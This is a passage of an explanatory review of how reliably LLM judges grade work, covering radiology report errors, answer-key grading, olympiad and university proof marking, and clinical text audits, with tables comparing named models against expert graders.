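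Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the exception. It caught 183 significant changes and accepted 168 harmless ones, using the same prompt and definitions as the other models. So a judge can do this task without overreacting, and an LLM can mostly follow the clinicians' line between serious and harmless changes. But Claude's tolerance depends on how the task is prompted. When Lu and colleagues split the task into two prompts, Claude's tolerance fell to 51% and LingShu's to 5.5%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so developers can't use the table to predict how a current judge will behave.

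MedGemma-4B missed half the significant changes yet accepted almost no harmless ones. This looks odd, because a judge that merely overreacts would reject most reports in both halves. The verdict rule may be the reason. It assigns no verdict when a judge lists no errors, so an empty answer can count against the judge in either half. The rule could also penalise a better judge for correctly not listing a harmless rewording. Some of the tolerance scores may therefore be too low, though the table doesn't show by how much.

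Some of the harmless labels are also debatable. One pair changes "A possible infiltrate is suggested" to "An infiltrate is likely present". (An infiltrate is a cloudy patch in the lung, often a sign of pneumonia.) Li and colleagues class this change as insignificant, but some doctors would treat a likely infiltrate sooner than a possible one. Li and colleagues also looked at an earlier collection in which six radiologists had counted the errors in the same reports. The radiologists agreed poorly about insignificant errors, with the average correlation between two radiologists ranging from about −.06 to .32 across different types of error, compared with .12 to .55 for significant errors. But this disagreement can't explain why GPT-5.1 accepted half as many harmless reports as Claude did, since both were tested with the same labels.

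Judges make this mistake less often on easier material. Lu and colleagues built 50 more pairs from Open-i, another collection of chest X-ray reports, which are shorter and simpler. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes on them. Qwen3-8B tolerated 19 of 25 harmless changes (76%), compared with 8% in the main test.

### One wrong label condemns the report

Each pair in the benchmark contains one planted change, but a report that a model writes from scratch will differ from the radiologist's in many places, because two writers rarely describe the same X-ray in the same words. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, an acceptable report fails if the judge mislabels any of those differences.

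Suppose a report has five harmless differences, and the judge has a 10% chance of mislabelling each one as significant, independently of the others. The chance that it labels all five correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59%. The other 41% of acceptable reports fail. In general, if the chance of mislabelling one difference is *p* and there are *n* differences:

share of acceptable reports that fail = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

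| Chance of mislabelling each difference | 1 difference | 5 differences | 10 differences | 20 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

If one mislabeled difference is enough to fail a report, a judge that labels 90% of harmless differences correctly will wrongly fail about two in three reports that contain ten of them. To keep wrongful failures to 5% on reports with only five harmless differences, it could mislabel no more than about one difference in a hundred.

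A judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A judge that objects to one cautious phrase will probably object to the next, which concentrates the mistakes in fewer reports. The share of acceptable reports that fail lies between 10%, if the judge mislabels either all five differences in a report or none, and 50%, if it never makes two mistakes in the same report.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge in the table, failed to accept 16% of reports with one harmless change. If that rate applied independently to each of five changes, it would fail to accept 58% of acceptable reports. This estimate is pessimistic because the benchmark's changes were meant to be borderline, and many ordinary differences in wording are easier to dismiss as harmless.

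The rule also inflates a judge's detection score, because it doesn't check which error the judge labelled significant. A judge could overlook the change from 3 cm to 8 cm, label a harmless phrase elsewhere in the report significant, and still get credit for catching a dangerous report. Hulu-Med-32B had a perfect detection score, but it also failed to accept 77% of the harmless changes, so that score is weak evidence that it can recognise a serious error.

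Lu and colleagues' rule is a gate, like the one in the medicine-leaflet example. It works only if the labels are nearly always right, and most of these judges weren't that accurate.

A developer can make a judge more lenient by changing how severe an error must be to count. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 inside FineRadScore, an existing method that corrects a report line by line and grades the severity of each correction. They ignored corrections below a chosen grade. GPT-5.1 then tolerated 68.5% of the harmless changes, up from 42.5%, but it caught 86.5% of the significant ones, down from 98.5%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works because Lu and colleagues picked the cut-off that performed best on the same 400 pairs.

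### Answer keys, model solutions and sources

Judges outside radiology make the same mistake when they treat any departure from a reference as an error. The clearest example is in question-answering tests, many of which come with a short list of accepted answers that doesn't include every correct one.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how this affects grades. Their main judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded short factual answers using only the list. Human annotators graded the answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge deducted an average of 0.16 to 0.20 from correct answers, depending on the prompt, and gave wrong answers an average of only 0.03 to 0.07. In an earlier set of 624 answers, pass/fail grading against the list wrongly failed 66 and wrongly passed 5. Most of the wrongful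 failures came from incomplete lists.

The lists' own labels have the same problem. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in the dataset are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are wrong.

These judges seem to penalize harmless differences because the list of accepted answers doesn't show whether a mismatch matters. Feng and colleagues took 26 answers that the dataset marked wrong but the annotators judged correct. Judges with only the list gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also had relevant facts from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Adding facts can make grading slightly worse when the list is complete. On the answers that the dataset marked correct, the simple pass/fail judge had a lower average error than Feng and colleagues' fact-checking grader (0.19 against 0.24).

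Grading against an answer key can reject answers for harmless differences even when no language model does the grading. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) had models answer 1,664 questions about breast cancer patients, and a simple program checked each answer for the expected words. The program rejected 78 of the best model's answers. A cancer specialist reviewed those 78 and found that 48 contained a clinically significant error. Of the other 30 (38%), 15 were correct and 15 contained an error with no clinical importance. This shows that part of the fault comes from grading by comparison, although it isn't evidence about LLM judges.

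Older research by Thakur and colleagues seems to contradict this, but it used a different standard from Feng and colleagues' study. Thakur and colleagues also used trivia questions with an answer key, and found that most of their judges leaned towards marking doubtful answers correct. Their human graders compared answers with the key, while Feng and colleagues' annotators looked up the facts. A judge can be more lenient than graders using the key and still reject many true answers. Some of Thakur and colleagues' judges even failed answers copied word for word from the key, but those models date from 2024 or earlier.

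A model solution can mislead a judge about longer work too. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked answers to school and textbook physics questions. When given a deliberately wrong solution, the judges gave some correct answers almost no marks because those answers differed from it. Gemini 3 Pro's rank correlation with human marks fell only from .85 with no solution to .74 with the wrong one, which barely reflects the marks those correct answers lost.

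Even a correct solution can cause trouble when a problem has several good ones. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of students' solutions 87% of the time, while the graduate assistants and an LLM agreed 67% of the time. When the assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. The LLM often disagreed with them because it had found a real mistake and graded it more harshly. But it also sometimes graded a solution lower because the student's approach differed from the instructor's, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

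The reference can also be the source text. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) took excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers and asked five models to state in one sentence what the speaker was trying to express, without repeating the wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, scored the sentences, and trained raters scored a sample of 60. In one excerpt, an interviewer says, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". A model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The raters gave this sentence an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the sentence introduced information "not explicitly stated". Another model response inferred that a teacher found an unreliable system frustrating. The raters gave it 4.22, and the judge again gave 2.

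In both cases the judge penalised the inference that the task required. This may be partly because the judge scored "faithfulness", which here meant staying grounded in the source, while people rated accuracy, nuance and clarity together. Overall, the judge still gave all five models higher average scores than people did, and it gave 5 for faithfulness to a sentence that people rated 2.22 because it echoed the topic and said little. Han and colleagues selected these examples for their unusually large disagreement, so we can't infer from them how common such cases are.

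### Is it better to be strict when a missed error is costly?

A hospital might know all this and still choose GPT-5.1 over Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a missed pneumothorax can kill a patient and a needless second reading takes a radiologist a few minutes. Whether that choice is sensible depends on how common dangerous reports are and how much worse a missed error is than a needless reading.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 generated reports, 1,000 of which contain a clinically significant error, and a radiologist rereads every report that the judge doesn't accept. If each judge performed as it did on the benchmark, the results would be:

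| Judge | Dangerous reports missed | Harmless reports reread | Share of reread reports that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 1,440 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 5,175 | 16% |
| LingShu-32B | 5 | 3,240 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 8,280 | 10% |

Compared with Claude, GPT-5.1 misses 70 fewer dangerous reports but causes 3,735 more needless readings, or about 53 for each extra error caught. GPT-5.1 is the better choice if a missed error is more than 53 times as bad as a needless reading, which is easy to believe when the error is life-threatening. If only 1% of the reports were dangerous, the ratio would be nearly 600, and choosing GPT-5.1 would be much harder to justify.

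But the argument works only if a judge has to reject harmless reports to catch dangerous ones, and the table doesn't support that. LingShu-32B missed no more of the dangerous reports than GPT-5.1 and caused 1,935 fewer needless readings. Qwen3-8B rejected far more harmless reports than either and still missed more of the dangerous ones. The reports it rejected were hardly more likely to be dangerous than reports picked at random, so using it to choose which reports to reread would be little better than having no judge. A hospital has good reason to want a judge that rarely misses serious errors, but a judge's strictness about harmless wording isn't evidence that it will catch them.

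The argument also depends on someone rereading the rejected texts, because otherwise the needless rejections go uncorrected. Feng and colleagues give an example from systems that withhold an answer unless their confidence is high enough. They used grades from exact matching, the strictest way to apply an answer key, to choose how such a system should calculate its confidence. In a pilot with 141 answers and a strict confidence threshold, the chosen method gave 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than using the model's stated confidence, and withheld only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions the chosen method again did worse overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

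In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tried telling an LLM judge to be strict when grading a university computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The prompt told the judge to give the minimum defensible score for faulty work and no partial credit for code that didn't run correctly. Two people had also marked every script, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35.

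Under this prompt, 14 of 17 open models had an average error of at least 8 points, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. The stronger commercial models did better but also became less accurate, with GPT-5.5's average error rising from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. Habibullah and colleagues attributed the increase in error to the two instructions about withholding credit, since changing the adjective that described the grader made little difference.

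Some of these judges had evidently identified merits in the work they failed. Habibullah and colleagues checked the written explanations from two of the models. In 20% of one model's zeros and 43% of the other's, the explanation listed partial credit that the student had earned.

On a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, the same prompt made ten of the open models less accurate and seven more accurate. With the ordinary prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked this exam too generously, so for some of them the extra strictness cancelled an existing error. A developer can't tell whether the prompt will make a judge more or less accurate without first comparing the judge's marks with human ones on the same kind of work.

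## Why do judges give high marks to work with a fatal error?

A judge can give a high mark to fatally flawed work because it misses the flaw, or because it notices the flaw but deducts too little. Mathematical proofs are useful for separating these two causes because a mathematician can usually tell which later steps an error ruins, which is much harder to do with a clinical note or a customer-service chat.

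### Why the marks for a proof don't simply add up

The International Mathematical Olympiad marks each proof from 0 to 7. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) divides this scale into four bands: 0 for an incorrect proof, 1 to 3 for partial progress, 4 to 6 for a nearly complete proof and 7 for a correct one. Graders often use a marking scheme, a rubric that divides a problem's 7 points among the main steps of a known solution.

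Scoring each step separately can overrate a proof because the steps depend on each other. Suppose a scheme gives 2 points for showing that a quantity is never negative, and 5 points for two later steps that use this fact. A contestant makes a mistake in the first step, and the quantity can in fact be negative. The later steps may follow correctly from the false claim, but they prove nothing about the problem. Adding up the points gives 5 out of 7, the score of a nearly complete proof, where an expert might give 0 or 1.

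Some schemes deal with this by using a cap, which is a mild gate. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the four steps of a problem are worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points. The last 2 are for proving a lemma, a smaller result that the main proof relies on. A partial proof of the lemma earns 1 point, so a contestant who did everything else correctly would have 6, but the scheme caps the total at 5 if the lemma is flawed.

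### Missing the flaw

Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 145 contest problems, and experts marked each proof. Six models then marked the same proofs. Each judge received the problem alone or with a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. The table shows how far the judge's average mark was above or below the experts'.

| Judge | Problem alone | With reference | With marking scheme | With both |
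|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every judge's marks were too high when it was given only the problem. Adding a marking scheme removed most of the excess, while adding only a reference solution removed much less. With both, every judge's marks were 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than with the scheme alone, which brought only o3's marks closer to the experts'.

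Without help, o3 gave weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2) about 1.7 points too many and strong proofs (5 to 7) about 0.8 too few. Both gaps seem to be relative to o3's own marks when it had the reference and the scheme, which matched the experts' marks on average. A judge that can't tell how good a proof is would produce the same pattern, because it would give middling marks to everything. So the extra 1.7 points aren't evidence that o3 detected the errors but gave them too little weight.

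The difference can be much larger on a single proof. For example, o3 wrote a proof for problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam competition, a contest for US and Canadian undergraduates. As an unaided judge, o3 called this proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With the reference and the scheme, it found that an inequality in the proof fails for some values, and gave it 1. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs on which the aided and unaided judges disagreed most. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental error.

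A judge's own mathematical ability affects whether it catches a fatal error. When o3 had no help, it over-marked work on problems it couldn't solve by 1.4 points on average. Newer models are much better at mathematics than o3, which dates from 2025, so they should miss fewer of these errors.

But judges still miss some fatal errors. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on university-level proofs. In one algebra problem, the statement to be proved was false. The experts gave 0 out of 1 to proofs that did not point this out, while nearly all the judges, including GPT-5.2 Pro, gave them 0.9.

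### Noticing the flaw and still giving credit

A judge may detect that a proof is wrong but underestimate how serious the error is. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark proofs that twelve models had written for two 2025 olympiads. Gemini separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but it almost never gave a mark below 3. Proofs with no progress therefore received marks meant for partial progress, and the average error was 2.32 points.

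Showing Gemini a similar reference solution barely changed its average error (2.27 points). When Gemini first used the reference solution to write a marking scheme, the average error fell to between 1.26 and 1.50 points, depending on how it wrote the scheme. On a second set of 90 proofs, the error fell from 1.76 points to as little as 1.19. Gemini had written all 90 proofs, which may have made it more generous. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini over-marked its own proofs by 1.42 points even with a scheme and a reference, but marked o3's proofs slightly lower than the experts did.

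When a judge gives a low mark that is still too high, we need its written comments to know whether it found the error. Ma and colleagues describe a proof by DeepSeek-R1 that fails because it relies on a false claim that a certain expression is never negative. Their best grader, ProofGrader, which combines five o3 runs, found the faulty step but treated it as unjustified rather than false, and gave partial credit.

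Gonzalez and colleagues provide more cases. They took 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses and had five models write proofs. Forty-eight experts marked the proofs, and so did seven LLM judges. Everyone used the same six marks:

- 1.0: the proof is complete.
- 0.9: it has one small oversight, such as a true statement left unexplained.
- 0.75: it has one small error that doesn't affect the rest.
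- 0.5: it has several small errors, or a medium one that carries over into other steps.
- 0.25: a large early error invalidates the rest, or small errors run throughout.
- 0: the proof is missing, irrelevant or completely wrong.

A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. The experts passed 67.7% of them. For every 1,000 proofs, the published rates work out roughly as follows:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed (of 323) | Sound proofs failed (of 677) |
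|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 |

DeepSeek-V3 passed about 40% of the flawed proofs, and its overall pass rate was the closest to the experts' only because it also failed many sound ones. Overscoring also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above.

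A judge can pass a flawed proof without forgiving a fatal error. The pass mark falls between 0.9 and 0.75, so a judge that calls one isolated error an oversight still passes the proof. The pass rates therefore combine small disagreements about severity with very large ones.

One of the clearer cases is an analysis problem that asks for a function that belongs to Lᵖ for one chosen value of *p* and for no other value. (A function is in Lᵖ if the *p*-th power of its size has a finite integral.) One model's function failed for every value below *p*. GPT-5.2 Pro pointed this out and said the model's proposed adjustment couldn't fix it, but still gave the proof 0.5. Gonzalez and colleagues consider this far too generous. However, the proof established part of what the problem asked for, and a grader could defend 0.5 under their scale.

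Other cases are harder to defend. Some models failed to answer, and their "proofs" were the problem statement followed by an error message, which the experts gave 0. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote that one of these contained no mathematical argument, yet gave it 0.5 for including the problem and its formatting. It also gave 0.25 to proofs of unrelated theorems because they were coherent.

However, Gonzalez and colleagues first asked each judge for a score alone, then showed it that score and asked for an explanation. A judge may have found the flaw only while writing the explanation, when it could no longer change the score. These cases show that the judge could recognise the flaw, but not that it had done so when it chose the mark.

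Human experts also give high marks to work with a fatal error. One problem asked for a Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons, which is impossible for six or more sets. An expert wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution was wrong and that such a construction seemed impossible, but still gave it 0.75. On the same problem, Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.5 to a solution it had described as an attempt to construct an impossible object.

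### Adding up points on a broken foundation

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, offer an explanation for these high marks. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. Two experts marked each proof. The LLM judges then marked the same proofs using a reference solution and a marking scheme.

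Problem 6 shows what can go wrong. Cupcakes stand in a circle, and each of *n* people scores every cupcake. Each person could cut the circle into *n* runs of neighbouring cupcakes, each worth at least 1 by that person's scores. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone receives at least 1 by their own scores.

The standard solution links people to the runs of cupcakes that they value at 1 or more. It then uses Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone in a group with a different item. The flawed proof links people to single cupcakes instead. This ruins the argument because someone who scores every cupcake at 0.25 has no links, even though any four neighbouring cupcakes are worth 1 to them. Hall's theorem is then no use for working out how to share the cupcakes.

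The experts gave this proof 0. Gemini 3 Pro marked it sixteen times, giving it 5.25 on average and 6 most often. In a typical attempt, it deducted points for the wrong definition, then gave full credit for the two later items in the marking scheme. Its explanation began "Despite the initial setup error" and then praised how the proof merged runs of cupcakes. This is stronger evidence than the comments in the previous study, because Gemini deducted for the error and credited the later steps in the same set of marks.

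Ospanov and colleagues argue that the scheme encourages this. The judge looks for each item in the scheme separately, so a proof that mentions Hall's theorem seems to have earned the points for it, even if the theorem doesn't apply.

Some smaller judges did worse with the scheme and reference than without them. The experts gave another flawed proof of the cupcake problem 0. Kimi K2.5 gave it an average of 0.69 when it saw only the problem and the proof, and it listed six major faults. When it also saw the scheme and reference, it gave the proof 7 in all sixteen attempts.

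| Judge | Average error, problem alone | Average error, with scheme and reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.88 | 2.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.44 | 3.07 |

This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that a marking scheme helped every judge they tested. The difference may come from the kinds of proofs used. Ospanov and colleagues made theirs by damaging correct solutions, so a ruined proof keeps the outline and much of the wording of the reference and will match many items in the scheme. Ma and colleagues used proofs that models wrote from scratch, and a bad one is less likely to resemble the reference. If this is right, marking schemes are least reliable for proofs that look like the expected answer but fail at one crucial point.

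A model's general ability doesn't determine how it will mark work that rests on an early error. Ospanov and colleagues say that larger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, carry an early error through to later items. But Gemini 3 Pro, also a leading model, over-marked the 48 proofs by 1.38 points on average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the same prompt, under-marked them by 0.62.

Defining the marks more strictly didn't solve the problem either. One prompt in the study defines only the marks 0, 1, 6 and 7, which leaves little room for generous partial credit, though the problem's own marking scheme takes priority over these definitions. Kimi K2.5 over-marked by 2.34 points with this prompt and by 2.15 with the ordinary one.

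### Making a judge argue for every mark

Ospanov and colleagues propose a grader called MABGrader. The name refers to the multi-armed bandit, a classic problem about choosing between slot machines whose payouts are unknown. The grader works in three steps:

1. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model writes the best case it can for giving the proof that mark.
2. The same model checks these cases against the proof, one at a time, and rates how fair each is from 1 to 5. A program converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1.
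3. After one check of each case, the program chooses which case to check next. It stops after 16 checks and selects a mark from the results.

To choose the next case, the program calculates a priority for each mark:

priority = average rating so far + 0.25 × √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the number of the current round and *n* is how many times the program has already checked the case for that mark. The second part is larger when *n* is small, so one unlucky rating doesn't rule out a mark.

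The argument for giving the cupcake proof a 0 was simply that applying a valid theorem to the wrong graph earns no marks. The argument for a 6 depended on the contestant having silently corrected the definition halfway through, which the proof didn't support. MABGrader chose 0, as the experts did.

The next table compares MABGrader with the most common of sixteen ordinary marks. The agreement score is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The two experts' agreement with each other was .76.

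| Judge | Average excess over experts (ordinary / MABGrader) | Agreement with experts (ordinary / MABGrader) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.62 / −0.60 | .64 / .66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 / +0.34 | .45 / .63 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.15 / +0.20 | .28 / .35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 / −0.98 | .30 / .57 |

The method helped the three generous judges most, though some of that improvement may come from stricter marking. In a second case, the experts gave a proof 5, but Gemini gave it 7 every time because it dismissed an algebraic error as a typo. MABGrader rated the arguments for 5 and 7 as equally strong, and chose 5 only because its code breaks ties in favour of the lower mark. The method turned Qwen3.5-27B from a generous judge into a harsh one.

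MABGrader must have ranked the proofs better as well as marking them more strictly. The correlation between Gemini's marks and the experts' marks rose from .52 to .63, and subtracting the same amount from every mark would have left it unchanged.

Most of the benefit seems to come from writing and checking the cases, and much less from the formula. When Qwen3.5-27B checked the case for every mark five times, for a total of 40 checks, agreement reached .56. With the formula, agreement reached .57 after 16 checks, so the formula's main advantage is that it requires fewer checks.

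Repeating the ordinary grading and taking the most common mark didn't help Gemini, whose sixteen attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs. Ospanov and colleagues conclude that the fault is systematic and that voting can't remove it. They are probably right about the cupcake proof, but they ran the judges at a setting that makes repeated answers very similar, which caused some of this agreement.

The evidence for MABGrader is still limited. It comes from 48 proofs with planted errors, covering only six problems. Ospanov and colleagues chose the value 0.25 in the formula by testing it on the same proofs. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem.

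### When a small slip costs too much

A judge that carries every error forward will mark some work too low. ProofGrader over-marked 10.8% of Ma and colleagues' proofs by more than a point and under-marked 12.2%.

In one of these under-marked proofs, o3 used a valid coordinate method on a geometry problem but mislabeled one point. ProofGrader then treated all the later statements about angles and lines as unproven, although a human reader could see which point o3 meant. Later steps in both this proof and the cupcake proof refer back to an error, but only the cupcake proof called for ProofGrader's reasoning, because correcting its definition means starting again. The geometry proof can be repaired by correcting the label.

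ProofGrader also penalised some errors twice. A proof could lose the points for a step, then lose more for the same mistake because the marking scheme also deducted points for major errors. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 began with wrong equations, abandoned them and wrote a valid proof. The human graders marked the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the abandoned attempt and gave almost no points.

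Judges can also mark work down for omitting explanations that experts consider unnecessary. In complex analysis, Gonzalez and colleagues found that Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 lower than the experts did on average, and DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower. They suggest that the experts accepted standard steps without a full derivation, while the judges deducted points for steps that weren't written out.

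Whether a judge is too harsh on a slip also depends on the marking rules, which differ more than one might expect:

| Rules | What a small slip costs |
|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 1 of 7 points (14%) for "negligible issues", 2 of 7 (29%) for "one small flaw" |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | 10% for an unexplained true step, 25% for an isolated error |
| Ma and colleagues' example scheme | 1 of 7 points (14%) for a minor gap |

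The Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of proofs with human verdicts, avoids these distinctions by labelling each proof as valid or invalid, with no partial credit. This makes agreement easier. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement between human graders on pass/fail verdicts, whereas their own two experts gave exactly the same mark out of 7 to only 58% of proofs. But a pass/fail label can't distinguish a proof with one repairable error from a worthless one, which is the distinction Gemini 2.5 Pro had most trouble with.

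## What changes when a judge's grades replace those of experts?

In 2025 three language models took the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a ruling. A candidate needs 50 points out of 100 to pass, and one fundamental error means failure whatever the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the examining committee gave the rulings 37, 30 and 8 points and found disqualifying errors in all three. GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave the same rulings 88, 90 and 85.

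Replacing the committee with GPT-4o would have changed three rulings from clear fails to comfortable passes. The committee and GPT-4o roughly agreed about style but disagreed about substance, above all about the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every ruling 0 points and GPT-4o gave every ruling 28. Three texts and one old judge can't show how often this happens, but it is useful to check which decisions would change when a judge replaces experts.

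### Replacing a hospital's experts

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, asked this question about documents from a German university hospital. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. The strongest commercial models were therefore not in the test. Clinicians had already graded four sets of documents:

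| Documents | Task | Experts per item |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Rate seven criteria from 1 to 5 | 3 or 4 |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Rate eight criteria from 1 to 5 and answer two yes/no questions | 4 or more |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by a model | Choose the better one on five criteria | 4 |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Say whether the section contains an error | 2 |

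For the substitution test, Pakull and colleagues compared the decisions of one of the best-aligned judges for each kind of task with the experts' consensus. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did the ratings and paired choices, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B looked for errors in the letters. Because the researchers chose these judges by their results on the same documents, the test probably makes the judges look slightly better than they are.

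The judge put 57.2% of the ratings in a different category from the experts' (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 64.8%). Some of these changes would also occur if a single expert replaced the panel. The human benchmark was an average error of 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries. All the judges had larger errors than this on the reports, but most did about as well as the benchmark on the nursing summaries.

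Replacing the experts' grades with the judge's changed the winner in 41.7% (26.9% to 58.4%) of the paired choices, or 73 of 175 decisions. Fourteen of these changes were inevitable because the experts had called a tie and the judge never did. The other 59 were reversals. The experts preferred the clinician's summary in 148 decisions and the judge preferred it in 116, and these totals imply that at least 46 of the 59 reversals favoured the model's summary. A developer who used this judge to compare a model with clinicians would therefore overrate the model.

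In the letters, Qwen3-235B missed about 10% (5% to 18%) of the sections in which an oncologist had marked a major or critical error. This was the lowest miss rate of any judge and prompt, and the highest was 87%. But the same judge had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts on this task, at .52. That score implies that it flagged roughly a third of the sections that contained no major or critical error, an estimate that hardly changes with the number of faulty sections. Some of these false alarms may be minor errors that the judge rated as serious. A version of the same model that reasons before it answers raised fewer false alarms but caught only 62% of the serious errors.

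The audit counted major and critical errors together, so we can't tell from the 10% figure how many of the missed errors were critical. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, the study that produced the letters, separates the two levels, and a single critical error makes a letter unfit for use. If a tenth of the faulty sections contained a critical error, a judge with a 10% miss rate could have missed every critical error or none.

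### Did the judge get the priorities wrong?

Pakull and colleagues conclude that the judge "inverted clinical priorities", because it overrated accuracy and succinctness and underrated thoroughness. They base this on signed errors, which measure how far the judge's average rating was above or below the experts'.

| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct | +1.31 | not given |
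| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

In these figures, the judge is lenient on some criteria and harsh on others. It rated each criterion separately, so it never had to weigh one against another. Like uniform harshness, this pattern isn't necessarily misweighting, because adding 0.66 to every summary's accuracy rating would leave the summaries in the same order.

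But a five-point scale has a maximum, and leniency near it causes misweighting. Suppose experts give one summary 5 for accuracy and 3 for thoroughness, and another summary 4 for both, so each totals 8. A judge grades accuracy one point higher than the experts where the scale allows, and thoroughness one point lower. The totals become 7 and 8, and the less accurate summary wins because its factual error no longer lowers its score.

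To find out whether this happened, we would need the judge's average rating at each level of the experts' ratings. If the judge rated higher than the experts by the same amount at every level, it would be lenient. If its accuracy rating barely fell as the experts' rating fell, it would be giving factual errors too little weight. The published evidence is suggestive at best. The judges' ratings diverged most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous, which Pakull and colleagues think is consistent with judges tending towards middling scores. However, their measure of divergence is strictest on unanimous items, and the judges' plain average error fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose.

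The judge overrated the "useful" criterion on one set of documents and underrated it on the other, which is also evidence against a fixed set of wrong priorities. It did overrate accuracy and thoroughness on both sets. Even if this is only leniency, it matters, because a hospital that accepted every report summary the judge rated 4 or more for accuracy would accept some that its experts had rated 3.

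### Balanced errors in suicide-risk ratings

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) seems much more reassuring. It tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Language models played the users in 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. The main ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "high potential for harm". An LLM judge, GPT-4o in the main analysis, rated the conversations using the same form.

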